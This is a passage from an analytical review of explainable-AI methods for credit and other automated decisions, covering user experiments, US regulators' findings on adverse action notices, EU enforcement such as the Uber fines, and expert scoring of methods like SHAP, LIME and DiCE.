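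Kaufman and colleagues compared six ways of displaying an explanation. These included ELI5, which is a table of the inputs' contributions, and ceteris paribus profiles, which are curves that show how the output changes as one input varies. Each participant saw seven loan scenarios in one display and answered questions about the model's decision, the most important input and which way each input pushed the result.

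| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris paribus profile | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The first four displays show how much each input contributed, and two of the three comprehension questions were about this. An anchor instead shows which facts were enough to fix the decision. The low scores for anchors and profiles therefore show that people can't easily work out contributions from them, not that people fail to understand the information they do convey. The researchers also based all six displays on the same order and size of contributions, taken from SHAP by default, so LIME's lead reflects how its charts present contributions rather than how LIME calculates them.

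### Readable models and overlooked mistakes

Readable models do best on the legal tests, but the best-known study of how people supervise them found that people did so less well than with models whose workings were hidden. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which about 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear formula with either two or eight inputs. Some participants could see the formula, while others saw only its output.

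People who saw the formula with two inputs were better at predicting its output but did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes. Reinhard and colleagues attribute the missed mistakes to the amount of information on display, which can stop people from spotting errors even when they can predict the model's output.

A short points table may help loan applicants but hinder loan officers. An applicant needs to work out how the lender would treat a different file, and participants did that better with a short, visible formula. An officer needs to notice when a file is unusual, for example because the applicant has just changed jobs for twice the pay, and following the arithmetic may distract from that. A lender that uses a scorecard still has to test whether its staff catch mistakes.

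### Whether people notice discrimination

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that predicts a pass for everyone. They showed 83 people eight candidates with the model's predictions and asked whether each candidate would pass.

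One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other attributes, and three similar candidates with their real exam results. Everything on the screen was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

The third group agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. Its rate of over-reliance, or following the model when it was wrong, was 89%, compared with 75%. It was also more satisfied with the explanation. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in each group that received more information. No participant worked out the whole rule.

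The experiment by Correll and colleagues shows the danger of a letter in which every sentence is accurate but the reason for the decision is missing. They did not test an explanation that named race and gender as the decisive inputs, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have missed the role of race and gender if told about it. Participants had eight cases to compare, whereas a refused applicant normally has one.

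A relevant explanation can help people recognise bias. The loan model in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues favoured men, and people who understood it better were more likely to consider it biased and less likely to trust it. To test whether better understanding caused these views, the researchers added explicit numbers to the ceteris paribus curves. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations and perceived bias by 0.22, while trust fell by 0.26. In a separate comparison, people who saw a fairer model perceived less bias and trusted it more.

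The same researchers also took a display that people understood well and made two versions of it, one simpler and one with extra curves. The version with curves reduced perceived bias by 0.27 standard deviations and raised trust by 0.20, although the model was the same and comprehension hardly changed. A lender could choose that version for innocent reasons, because the curves do add information.

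People who perceive bias in a model have not necessarily detected it correctly. Some participants called even the fairer model discriminatory because its listed inputs included sex and age. Participants also trusted the model far more if they expected it to give them a loan, or agreed that it should refuse them. Approved customers are therefore unlikely to report discrimination.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) told decision-makers directly how biased the AI supposedly was. Forty-eight Americans made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated both the advice and the charts. They measured the gap between each participant's parole denial rates for Black and white candidates, and found it was smallest with the chart.

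But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. The last column shows the average gap expected if participants tossed a coin for every candidate.

| Condition | Decisions | Average gap (percentage points) | Gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 | 27 |
| With AI advice | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| With advice and bias chart | 32 | 14 | 14 |

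Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study showed no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions. But the results match coin tosses so closely that the number of decisions could explain the whole improvement on this measure. A bias warning is still worth testing, with equal numbers of decisions in each condition.

### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines this bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The experiments give little reason to think that adding an explanation is enough. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing on human oversight, examines the assumption that explainable AI improves oversight.

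Professional experience doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. Participants were equally likely to follow the advice of either AI. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. The experiment did not compare kinds of explanation, so a good explanation might have helped. Still, the sample is closer to the staff Article 14 covers than any group of online volunteers.

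In the experiment by Bogani and colleagues, people who saw a model's concepts did better on emails that the model had misclassified, which is the most encouraging result for explanations. People could check concepts such as "time pressure" against the email itself, whereas a loan officer has no comparable way to check a contribution of −15 for debt.

Before selling a system, a provider can test whether its explanations help officers catch errors. It could insert known errors into a set of files, give the files to officers with and without the explanation, and count how many errors each group catches and how many correct scores it overrides. The second count is needed because officers who override every score would catch every error.

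### Explanations as grounds for a challenge

None of the experiments described here gave people a decision about themselves and let them choose whether to appeal. This is a serious gap because the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive both connect explanations with a person's ability to challenge a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation methods are of limited value for contesting decisions, but they support this with analysis and proofs rather than observed appeals.

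A suitable experiment would need both wrong and correct refusals, and some downside to appealing. Suppose 100 participants receive a wrong refusal and 100 receive a correct one. If one letter leads 60 people in each group to appeal, and another leads 50 people with wrong refusals and 10 with correct ones to appeal, the first produces more successful appeals, but half of its appeals would fail. The second helps people tell wrong refusals from correct ones. Researchers would also need to vary the kind of mistake, because a letter that lists the recorded data could reveal that someone's years in the job were entered wrongly without helping anyone notice an unfair rule.

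Invented decisions are a weak substitute for real ones. Röber and colleagues paid participants £1.50 for a session of 16 to 30 minutes, with a chance to win a £50 gift card. Someone refused a mortgage has far more reason to study a letter, ask a relative or call an adviser, so such experiments may underestimate what people can learn. They may also overestimate it, because participants get instructions and practice and are not coping with bad news. Loan officers see scores for months and may learn a model's weaknesses or stop looking for them, but a single session cannot show either effect. Reinhard and colleagues found few field experiments, and many of the studies they reviewed used mock-ups instead of working AI systems.

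### Patients and readers with low literacy or numeracy

According to figures cited in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026), between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding and using the health information they need. Older, poorer and rural people have more difficulty. Education helps only partly, since many highly educated people struggle with medical probabilities. In Ankolekar's example, an AI rates a scan 87% likely to show cancer. The radiologist gets that number and a heat map, but can't tell her patient why the AI gave that rating.

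More technical detail is unlikely to help, because patients overloaded with information tend to defer to the doctor, who may already have deferred to the AI. Ankolekar cites a study of mammogram readings in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists more likely to make the wrong diagnosis, whatever their level of experience.

Ankolekar also reads the AI Act as giving patients a legal basis to demand explanations of AI-driven recommendations. That reading seems too broad for most diagnostic software, since Article 86 generally doesn't cover AI in medical devices.

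The experiments on loans and house prices provide little evidence about these readers. Almost all participants in the study by Röber and colleagues had a university degree, and even they could not predict the model's outputs. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* cites an argument by Grote and Paulo that interpreting algorithmic explanations correctly requires both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which one can't assume lay people have.

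Ankolekar proposes judging an explanation by whether patients can afterwards say what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what the alternatives are. A lender could test two versions of a refusal in the same way. One might tell the applicant that she owes 12,000 euros and would have got the loan if she had owed 3,000, while the other gives both figures as percentages of her income. The lender could then check which version customers can repeat correctly.

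### Where people and computational tests disagree

Computational tests usually give higher scores to counterfactuals that stay close to the person's file. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked 20 online workers which counterfactuals they preferred. The standard closeness measure matched their choice in only 64% of cases, while a model of how people weigh the effort of different changes predicted preferences with 84% accuracy. The pilot was small, and people may prefer a counterfactual they cannot carry out, but the result fits the earlier objection that a counterfactual close to the person's file can still require a difficult change.

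Anchors with perfect precision are provably informative for more kinds of model than SHAP values are, but people in the experiments scored much higher with displays of contributions than with anchors. This was partly because the questions suited contributions. People may also feel that they have understood a list of contributions because it doesn't require them to think about other cases.

The hardest conflict is between faithfulness and ease of reading. Reinhard and colleagues report trade-offs in the experimental literature between the accuracy of explanations and the mental effort they require. In the running example, a lender could shorten its letter by giving the applicant her score of 20 and the basic rates for income, debt and years in the job, but leaving out the 10-point penalty. She would probably find that letter easier to follow. But if she then got a raise to 40,000 euros and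 still owed 12,000, she would calculate a score of 50 from those rates and not reapply, even though the lender would have given her 60 points and the loan.

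## Explanations given by systems in use

US lenders have the longest record of explaining score-based decisions to the people affected, because credit law already required reasons when lenders began using machine learning. Their letters, and the complaints and inspections that follow, show what explanations organisations give when the law requires them.

### From a score to a printed reason

A lender that uses a machine learning model needs three steps to turn a score into an adverse action notice. It first calculates how much each input counted against the applicant, for instance with SHAP. It then groups the inputs under reasons the applicant can understand, and finally lists the reasons that counted most. Tests of SHAP and LIME cover only the first step, but the grouping can change the notice just as much.

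Suppose an applicant loses points on five inputs compared with the lender's reference applicant.

| Input | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Income | 20 |
| Time in job | 15 |
| Card balances | 9 |
| Share of card limits used | 8 |
| Number of cards near their limit | 7 |

If every input has its own reason, a letter with two reasons lists income and time in the job. If the three card inputs share the reason "card debt", the letter lists card debt first, with 24 points, then income, and leaves out time in the job. Both letters are based on the same calculation. A lender with hundreds of inputs has to group them, so somebody has to decide which ones belong together.

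Many lenders have for years worded their notices using generic government-issued checklists, with entries such as insufficient income or lack of credit history, according to The Financial Brand's *Banks*. A checklist works for a scorecard built on those same facts but works badly for a model that marks an applicant down for, say, the shops where she uses her card. The nearest entry on the list may be "insufficient income", which would lead her to check her payslips instead of her card records. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes the notices as part of a wider framework that lets people act on decisions based on inaccurate data, which they can't do if the notice directs them to the wrong data.

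The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded in a circular that lenders that use AI may not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons do not accurately or specifically identify the real ones (CFPB, 2023).

### What federal examiners found

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) covers inspections of auto lenders whose credit scoring models in some cases used more than a thousand input variables. Examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their adverse action notices complied with the law, including in how they selected the reasons they gave. The lenders had also not validated that their selection process produced accurate results. Examiners told them to test and validate the process. The lenders then changed their policies and submitted validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing at the time of publication.

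These findings show that the lenders could not demonstrate that the reasons in their letters were true, but they do not establish that the reasons were false. That is still troubling, because the letters must "accurately describe" what a lender considered. The CFPB does not name the methods the lenders used, so the findings are evidence of weak checks by the lenders but not evidence against SHAP or any other technique.

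The Bureau did not publish a test that would satisfy it. One simple check is to change the inputs named in a letter to the reference applicant's values and rerun the model. In the running example, the refused applicant scores 20. Reference applicant A earns 40,000 euros, has debt of 30% and has spent six years in her job. When the refused applicant is compared with A, SHAP gives time in the job and income as the two main reasons. A letter naming these reasons passes the check because changing those two inputs raises her score to 70, while changing either of the other two pairs raises it only to 60.

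But a letter based on reference B also passes the check. B earns 60,000 euros, has debt of 20% and has spent three years in her job. The letter names income and debt, and changing those to B's values raises the score to 110, more than changing any other pair would. The check can catch a faulty calculation or a mislabelled reason, but it can't show which reference the lender should use. A thousand inputs also form 499,500 pairs, so a lender would have to compare the named pair with a sample of the others.

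Examiners also found that the number of inputs made it difficult for lenders to monitor whether any variables, alone or in combination, stood in for characteristics such as race or sex. The auto lenders had no adequate process for reviewing inputs for this risk before putting them into a model. They kept some inputs that their own analysis had identified as most predictive of protected characteristics, without evidence of a clear business reason for keeping them. A lender can accurately name such an input as a principal reason in a letter, but the applicant will have no way of knowing what it stands in for.

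At credit card lenders, examiners went further and built alternative models after finding disproportionately negative outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. They used open-source debiasing software and the lenders' own type of algorithm to look for models that would reduce the disparities. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to do so meaningfully while predicting about as well. These alternatives are a real example of the many near-equal models described earlier.

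### Whether the guidance still stands

The CFPB withdrew both the circular on checklists and the 2022 circular on complex models on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents covered by the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal is not necessarily final, because the Bureau is still reviewing which guidance to keep.

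The trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), however, reports that the Bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026. Its message is much the same as that of the withdrawn circular 2022-03, which also dates from May. The similarity suggests a possible mix-up, and a lender should not rely on the new circular without seeing the Bureau's own text.

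The duty to give accurate reasons comes from Regulation B and its official commentary, so it does not depend on any circular. The Bureau amended the regulation in April 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes three main changes, none of which concerns adverse action notices. One change, in force since 21 July 2026, removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Examiners therefore have much less basis in Regulation B for telling a card lender to look for a less discriminatory model, though they can still ask an auto lender to prove that its stated reasons are accurate.

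They may ask less often. Cooley also reports that another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has deferred its upcoming fair lending examinations.

### Testing the tools that lenders buy

Lenders often buy explanation software instead of writing it, and a vendor's own tests are weak evidence that it works. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, therefore arranged an outside evaluation with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Its report, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), updates results first published in April 2022 and covers tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source ones, including SHAP.

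According to FinRegLab, a lender needs to identify reliably what drives its model's prediction for one applicant, what drives predictions for particular groups, including minorities, and what drives the model's behaviour overall. The lender needs the first to write an adverse action notice, the second to find discrimination, and the third to manage the model. A tool may do well at one of these and badly at another, so a lender that buys a good fairness tool still has to test it for use in adverse action notices.

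According to a paper from the same project, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, the researchers judged the tools on fidelity, consistency and usability. Fidelity is close to what other literature on explainable AI calls faithfulness. Consistency matters because a lender should not give different reasons for the same refusal after changing its software. The researchers judged usability by whether a tool's output helps a lender meet its legal duties. In fair lending, that meant whether the tool could identify less discriminatory alternative models, which federal examiners later searched for at credit card lenders. The researchers also compared automated debiasing with lenders' traditional strategies.

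Overall, FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* concludes that the tools "hold promise" and that regulatory guidance could encourage more consistent and responsible use, but it does not certify them for use in refusal letters. Someone still needs to check a promising tool on the lender's own model, which examiners found the auto lenders had not done. Two years after FinRegLab called for more guidance, the Bureau withdrew its existing guidance.

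The evaluation tested only what the tools produce. A lender still has to choose a reference, group the inputs and write the letter, and good software can't prevent mistakes in those steps.

### What people in Europe received when they asked

European law gives people a right to ask about automated decisions, and some of the best-documented failures have little to do with explanation methods. In December 2023 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber 10 million euros after complaints from French drivers. According to *UBER*, a notice from the French data protection authority (CNIL), the company had not provided data requested under the right of access in an accessible format, and it gave drivers information about the processing of their data in English. The form for exercising their rights was not easy enough to find or use in the drivers' app, and the privacy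 statement was incomplete. Drivers could not have used even a perfect counterfactual explanation if they couldn't open the file or read the language.

Credit customers have had more success in court since the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which required an account of the procedure actually applied to a person's data. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later, on 28 May 2025, and ordered a credit agency to supply compliant information within four weeks. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists later decisions in Austria and Germany.

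| Date | Decision | Main issue |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Austrian court orders a credit agency to supply information | Explanation |
| September 2025 | Austrian data protection authority finds automated credit scoring indicators unlawful | Automation |
| November 2025 | German administrative court orders SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations | Explanation |
| August 2026 | Berlin court upholds an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before site visits | Automation |

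The two decisions on explanation confirm that people can enforce their right to an explanation. They are less useful to a company choosing a method, because an order to explain a calculation does not establish whether a list of contributions, a counterfactual or a full points table would be enough.

In March 2026, four months after the German order, SCHUFA introduced a scorecard that lets consumers calculate their own scores. The order may not have caused the change, since replacing a credit bureau's main score probably takes longer than four months. The new scorecard does not explain old decisions. Someone whom a lender refused because of SCHUFA's previous score would need an explanation of that score, along with the data SCHUFA held at the time.

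More detailed guidance may come from the Netherlands. In April 2026 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on a 31-page draft about the right to an explanation. PPC Land reports that the draft covers the boundary between general and specific explanations, and how far trade secrets can limit disclosure.

### The Uber fine of 2026

In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems automatically deactivated a driver's account for a time if they flagged suspected fraud or the driver's customer ratings were too low. If ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive.

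The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not sufficiently informed drivers about automated decision-making. The first violation was about the lack of a person in the process. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Even a perfect explanation of each deactivation would not have cured the first violation.

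The second violation did concern transparency, but mainly at an earlier stage. The European Data Protection Board's summary cites Article 13, which covers what a company must tell people when it collects their data. Uber should have told drivers in advance that software could deactivate them. The published decision does not divide the fine between the two violations, as PPC Land points out, so nobody can calculate how much of it was for the missing information.

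A rule that deactivates drivers below a certain rating is about as simple as a model can be, so Uber could have explained it in one sentence without an advanced explanation method. Decisions about suspected fraud are harder to explain. According to TechSpot, the systems flagged drivers for allegedly taking unnecessary detours to raise fares, or for accepting trips they did not intend to complete. A driver accused of making a detour needs to know which trip and which part of the route were flagged so that he can show, for example, that the road was closed. An accurate but general reason such as "irregular trip behaviour" would not help him do this.

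Uber has appealed, and no court has yet ruled. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), the company calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It also argues that a human was always involved in permanent deactivations, that drivers could appeal, and that it ended the practices years ago. The figure of 126 covers one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, so it understates how many people the decision concerns. The dispute over human involvement matters more, because the authority's main finding would narrow considerably if a court accepted Uber's account of permanent deactivations.

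### When the organisation that must explain lacks the records

Unlike Uber, which ran its own systems, many lenders and employers buy theirs, so one organisation must explain decisions made with a model that another holds. According to Federal Financial Analytics' *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, the Bureau's 2022 circular made US lenders responsible for their notices even if a third party had supplied the model. The circular is no longer in effect, but Regulation B still places the duty on the lender. In the EU, the *SCHUFA* ruling partly solved the problem for credit scores by making the credit bureau responsible when lenders draw strongly on its score. Article 86 of the AI Act instead places the duty on the deployer.

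The supply chain can involve more than two companies. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes decisions that emerge from models, data sources, software services and human interventions that different organisations control. Companies that connect to an AI service often log its inputs and outputs but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the thresholds or the later processing that shaped the result. Suppliers also update or replace hosted models, so a system may behave differently from how it did when the company tested it.

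This can make even an exact explanation method fail. Suppose the lender in the running example rents its formula from a provider and records only each applicant's data and the outcome.

1. In April, the formula gives the applicant 20 points, including the 10-point penalty for high debt and a short time in the job. The lender records "refused".
2. In June, the provider changes the penalty so that it applies only to debt above 45% of income. Her debt is 40%.
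3. In October, she asks for an explanation. The lender runs her April data through the current formula, which gives her 30 points, and calculates exact SHAP values.

| Input | Contribution in April, against reference A | Contribution calculated in October |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −20 | −20 |
| Debt | −15 | −10 |
| Time in job | −25 | −20 |
| Total | −60 | −50 |

The October values are completely faithful to the October formula, but they leave out the penalty that applied to her and show time in the job, the main reason in April, tied with income. Because both formulas refuse her, nothing alerts the lender to the mistake, and she could not detect it either. CK, the customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case, at least received a profile that visibly contradicted the refusal.

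If the lender had recorded the score of 20, it would have noticed that something had changed but not known what. To reconstruct the decision, it needs the data exactly as the model received them, the model version and the threshold, and the provider has to keep a working copy of that version. To reproduce the reasons in a letter, the lender also needs the reference group and the settings of the explanation software. US lenders must keep applications and stated reasons for 25 months, but an examiner can't check those reasons against a model that no longer exists. A lender should therefore make sure that its contract with the provider covers these records before it refuses its first applicant.

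### What published cases cannot show

Fines and judgments depend on people knowing enough to complain. Almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they can ask for a person to intervene when a computer makes a decision about them, according to a survey published by the Dutch authority in April 2026 and reported by PPC Land. Most people who receive a poor explanation probably never appear in any case. Authorities also act on few of the cases they see. Between 2018 and 2023, the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of cases. A lack of fines is therefore little evidence of how well companies explain their decisions.

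Inspections reach companies that nobody has complained about, but the published results are hard to count because the CFPB refers to lenders in the plural to keep them anonymous, and warns that a finding may concern only one institution. Its public record is also shrinking. *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* (Berry, 2026) describes the removal of more than a decade of consumer guidance and public records from the Bureau's website. In August 2026 the Bureau said it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints because they are one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). The accounts are one-sided, but they were among the few places where outsiders could read what refused applicants thought their letters meant.

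The evidence also becomes available late. The French drivers complained in 2020 about practices that Uber has since ended, and the authority didn't decide until 2026. The decision may still be overturned. An analysis from May 2026, cited by PPC Land, found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the 7.1 billion euros in announced GDPR fines.

These cases don't show which explanation methods work better than others. Neither the Bureau's findings nor the published summary of the Uber decision names the method used, and companies have little reason to volunteer the information. An authority could find out much more by drawing a random sample of refusal letters and recomputing the reasons with the model version that made each decision. If 15 out of 300 letters were wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 3% and 8%. The authority could then compare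 lenders that use different methods, if those lenders had kept the necessary records.

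## Assessments by lawyers, practitioners and scoring schemes

Published fines and inspections do not show companies which explanation method to choose, so many will ask experts. Experts can help where a question combines law and technology, since no computational test can determine what "clear and meaningful" requires. But their answers depend on who they are and what they were shown. An expert's guess about what customers will understand is also weaker evidence than an experiment with customers.

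### Scoring ten methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues collected 30 surveys that together covered over 100 explanation methods, and concentrated on those that at least ten surveys cited. They used expert judgement to give numerical scores to ten post-hoc methods, including SHAP, LIME, anchors and DiCE. Three of the ten approximate the opaque model with a more readable decision tree, set of rules (RuleFit) or set of rules chosen with the help of SHAP (RuleSHAP). CEM searches for the smallest set of facts whose presence or absence determines the outcome. Partial dependence plots show how the average output changes as one input varies, and ICE plots draw that curve separately for each person.

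Each method was rated from 1 to 5 on seven properties. Three are about faithfulness: whether the explanation includes only inputs that mattered, whether it includes all of them, and whether it covers the model's full reasoning. Two are about robustness, meaning stability and resistance to manipulation. The last two are brevity and level of detail.

A legal expert on the team worked out which properties each article of the AI Act demands. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, an optional one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. For each group of properties *p*, the scheme then calculates

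$$w_p=\frac{\sum_{s}\lambda_s\,(r_s/5)}{\sum_{s}\lambda_s}$$

where *r<sub>s</sub>* is the method's rating on property *s* and *λ<sub>s</sub>* the legal weight. The compliance score is the average of the groups that the article requires.

Before scoring, a filter removes methods that do not fit the legal provision. Article 86 concerns a single decision already made, which excludes partial dependence plots because they describe the whole model. Article 11 requires documentation of the whole model in advance, which excludes LIME, anchors, CEM and DiCE.

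The SHAP ratings relevant to Article 86 are 5 and 5 for faithfulness, 4 and 4 for robustness, and 3 for brevity.

1. Faithfulness: both properties are mandatory, so the result is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.0.
2. Robustness: stability is mandatory and resistance to manipulation partly required, so the result is (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.8.
3. Brevity: 3 / 5 = 0.6.
4. Overall: (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80.

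Sovrano and colleagues print only the top three methods for each measure. The other figures below follow from their ratings and formula.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
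| ICE | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| RuleFit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Decision tree imitating the model | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scores highest for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for Article 11 (0.76). RuleSHAP is second (0.70 and 0.73) and partial dependence plots are third (0.65 and 0.70). Sovrano and colleagues suggest that companies keep SHAP results in the technical file and show users simpler rules or trees. This is sensible if the company also checks that the rules or trees agree with the model.

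### How firm the ranking is

Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for initial ratings, compared these with the research literature and changed every one. The published ratings are therefore their own judgement, though ChatGPT's estimates may have influenced it. The researchers settled disagreements by rereading the literature together, so the ratings represent one team's consensus, and another team might reach different ones.

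Small changes in the ratings can change the ranking. Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the ranking stayed the same, but they did not vary the ratings. Under Article 11, lowering SHAP's rating for level of detail by one point would reduce its score to 0.69, behind RuleSHAP and partial dependence plots. Under Article 86, SHAP has a larger lead, which depends partly on its rating of 4 for stability. That rating may be too high when a lender estimates SHAP values by sampling, since Hwang and colleagues found that the top reason often changed between runs. If SHAP were rated 1 for stability, as LIME is, it would score 0.67 and anchors would lead.

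Averaging is a more serious problem. Sovrano and colleagues describe faithfulness and robustness as a non-negotiable legal baseline, yet their formula lets a method make up for failing on either with high ratings elsewhere. A hypothetical method with the lowest rating on faithfulness and the highest on everything else would score (0.2 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.73 under Article 86 and come second, even though its stable, short explanations would be wrong. A minimum rating for each mandatory property would prevent this. Also, the lowest possible score is 0.2, not 0, so a score of 0.80 does not mean 80% compliance.

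The decision tree in the table scores low because it only imitates an opaque model, and the imitation can be wrong. Sovrano and colleagues left out models that are interpretable by design and make the decisions themselves. The low score is therefore no argument against a lender using a short tree to make its decisions, since that tree imitates nothing.

### Why SHAP can score 1.0 and still be uninformative

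SHAP's full marks for faithfulness are compatible with the proof that an applicant can learn nothing from SHAP values about how a model treats other people, because the two results are about different things. Sovrano and colleagues ask whether an explanation names the inputs that influenced this output and no others. In the running example, SHAP gives contributions to income, debt and time in the job, which all influenced the score, and would give zero to an input that the formula does not contain. The proof concerns what the applicant can conclude about someone else, such as a colleague with five years in the job. If she has to allow for a model of any complexity, she can't conclude anything about the colleague from the three contributions, even though they are correct.

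Full marks are generous even for the first question, because SHAP can assign zero to an input that matters. Suppose a longer job history raises a score by 10 points if SHAP changes it before debt, and lowers it by 10 points if SHAP changes it afterwards. SHAP averages the two effects, so job history gets zero. The version of SHAP based on averages can also include inputs that the model never used.

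The scheme also has no rating for whether a person can use an explanation to challenge a decision, although that is a main reason the law requires explanations. Lawyers are better placed to judge whether an explanation can be used this way.

### Lawyers judge four explanations of a refused loan

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to assess explanations under the GDPR. They contacted about thirty people, received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. Participants acted as a bank's internal legal consultant. The bank used a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to decide on loans. It had correctly refused one customer and wrongly refused another, who would have repaid.

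Every participant saw a global SHAP chart, which ranks inputs across all customers, and two of three explanations of the individual refusal. The three explanations were a SHAP chart for that customer, a table of counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of rules from a method called LORE. One LORE rule gives the reason for the refusal, and the other gives the conditions that would have led to approval.

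| Explanation | People who judged it | Clear to an average customer | Enough to contest the decision | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No | No |
| SHAP for the customer | 8 | Divided | Divided | No |
| DiCE | 6 | Mostly not | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| LORE | 4 | Divided | As many unsure as against | Divided |

The experts' comments explain some of these verdicts. They wanted the global chart to include something about the customer's own case. One suspected the chart would mislead people into thinking that moving money from savings to a checking account would help. Another pointed out that DiCE lets customers check whether the bank entered their data correctly, while someone else could not see how it would reveal discrimination. One interviewee found the explanations unclear to "even me, who has read a paper or two", and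 several asked for plain text alongside or instead of charts.

This ranking differs from the one by Sovrano and colleagues, who put SHAP well ahead of DiCE. The rankings differ partly because Sovrano and colleagues deliberately ignored presentation, while the lawyers judged the charts and tables they were shown. A lender could keep the SHAP values and present them in sentences instead of a chart. The difference could also easily disappear, because a small majority among six people may depend on one person.

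The experts gave much the same answers about the wrong refusal as about the correct one. That is reasonable if they were judging what the bank owes every customer. But the study therefore provides no evidence that any of the four explanations helped expose the bank's mistake.

No questionnaire respondents thought that the explanations created a conflict between the bank's interests and the customer's, but some interviewees did. The questionnaire told participants to assume that the bank was truthful, so it ruled out the situation that worries Bordt and colleagues, in which a lender picks the explanation that suits it.

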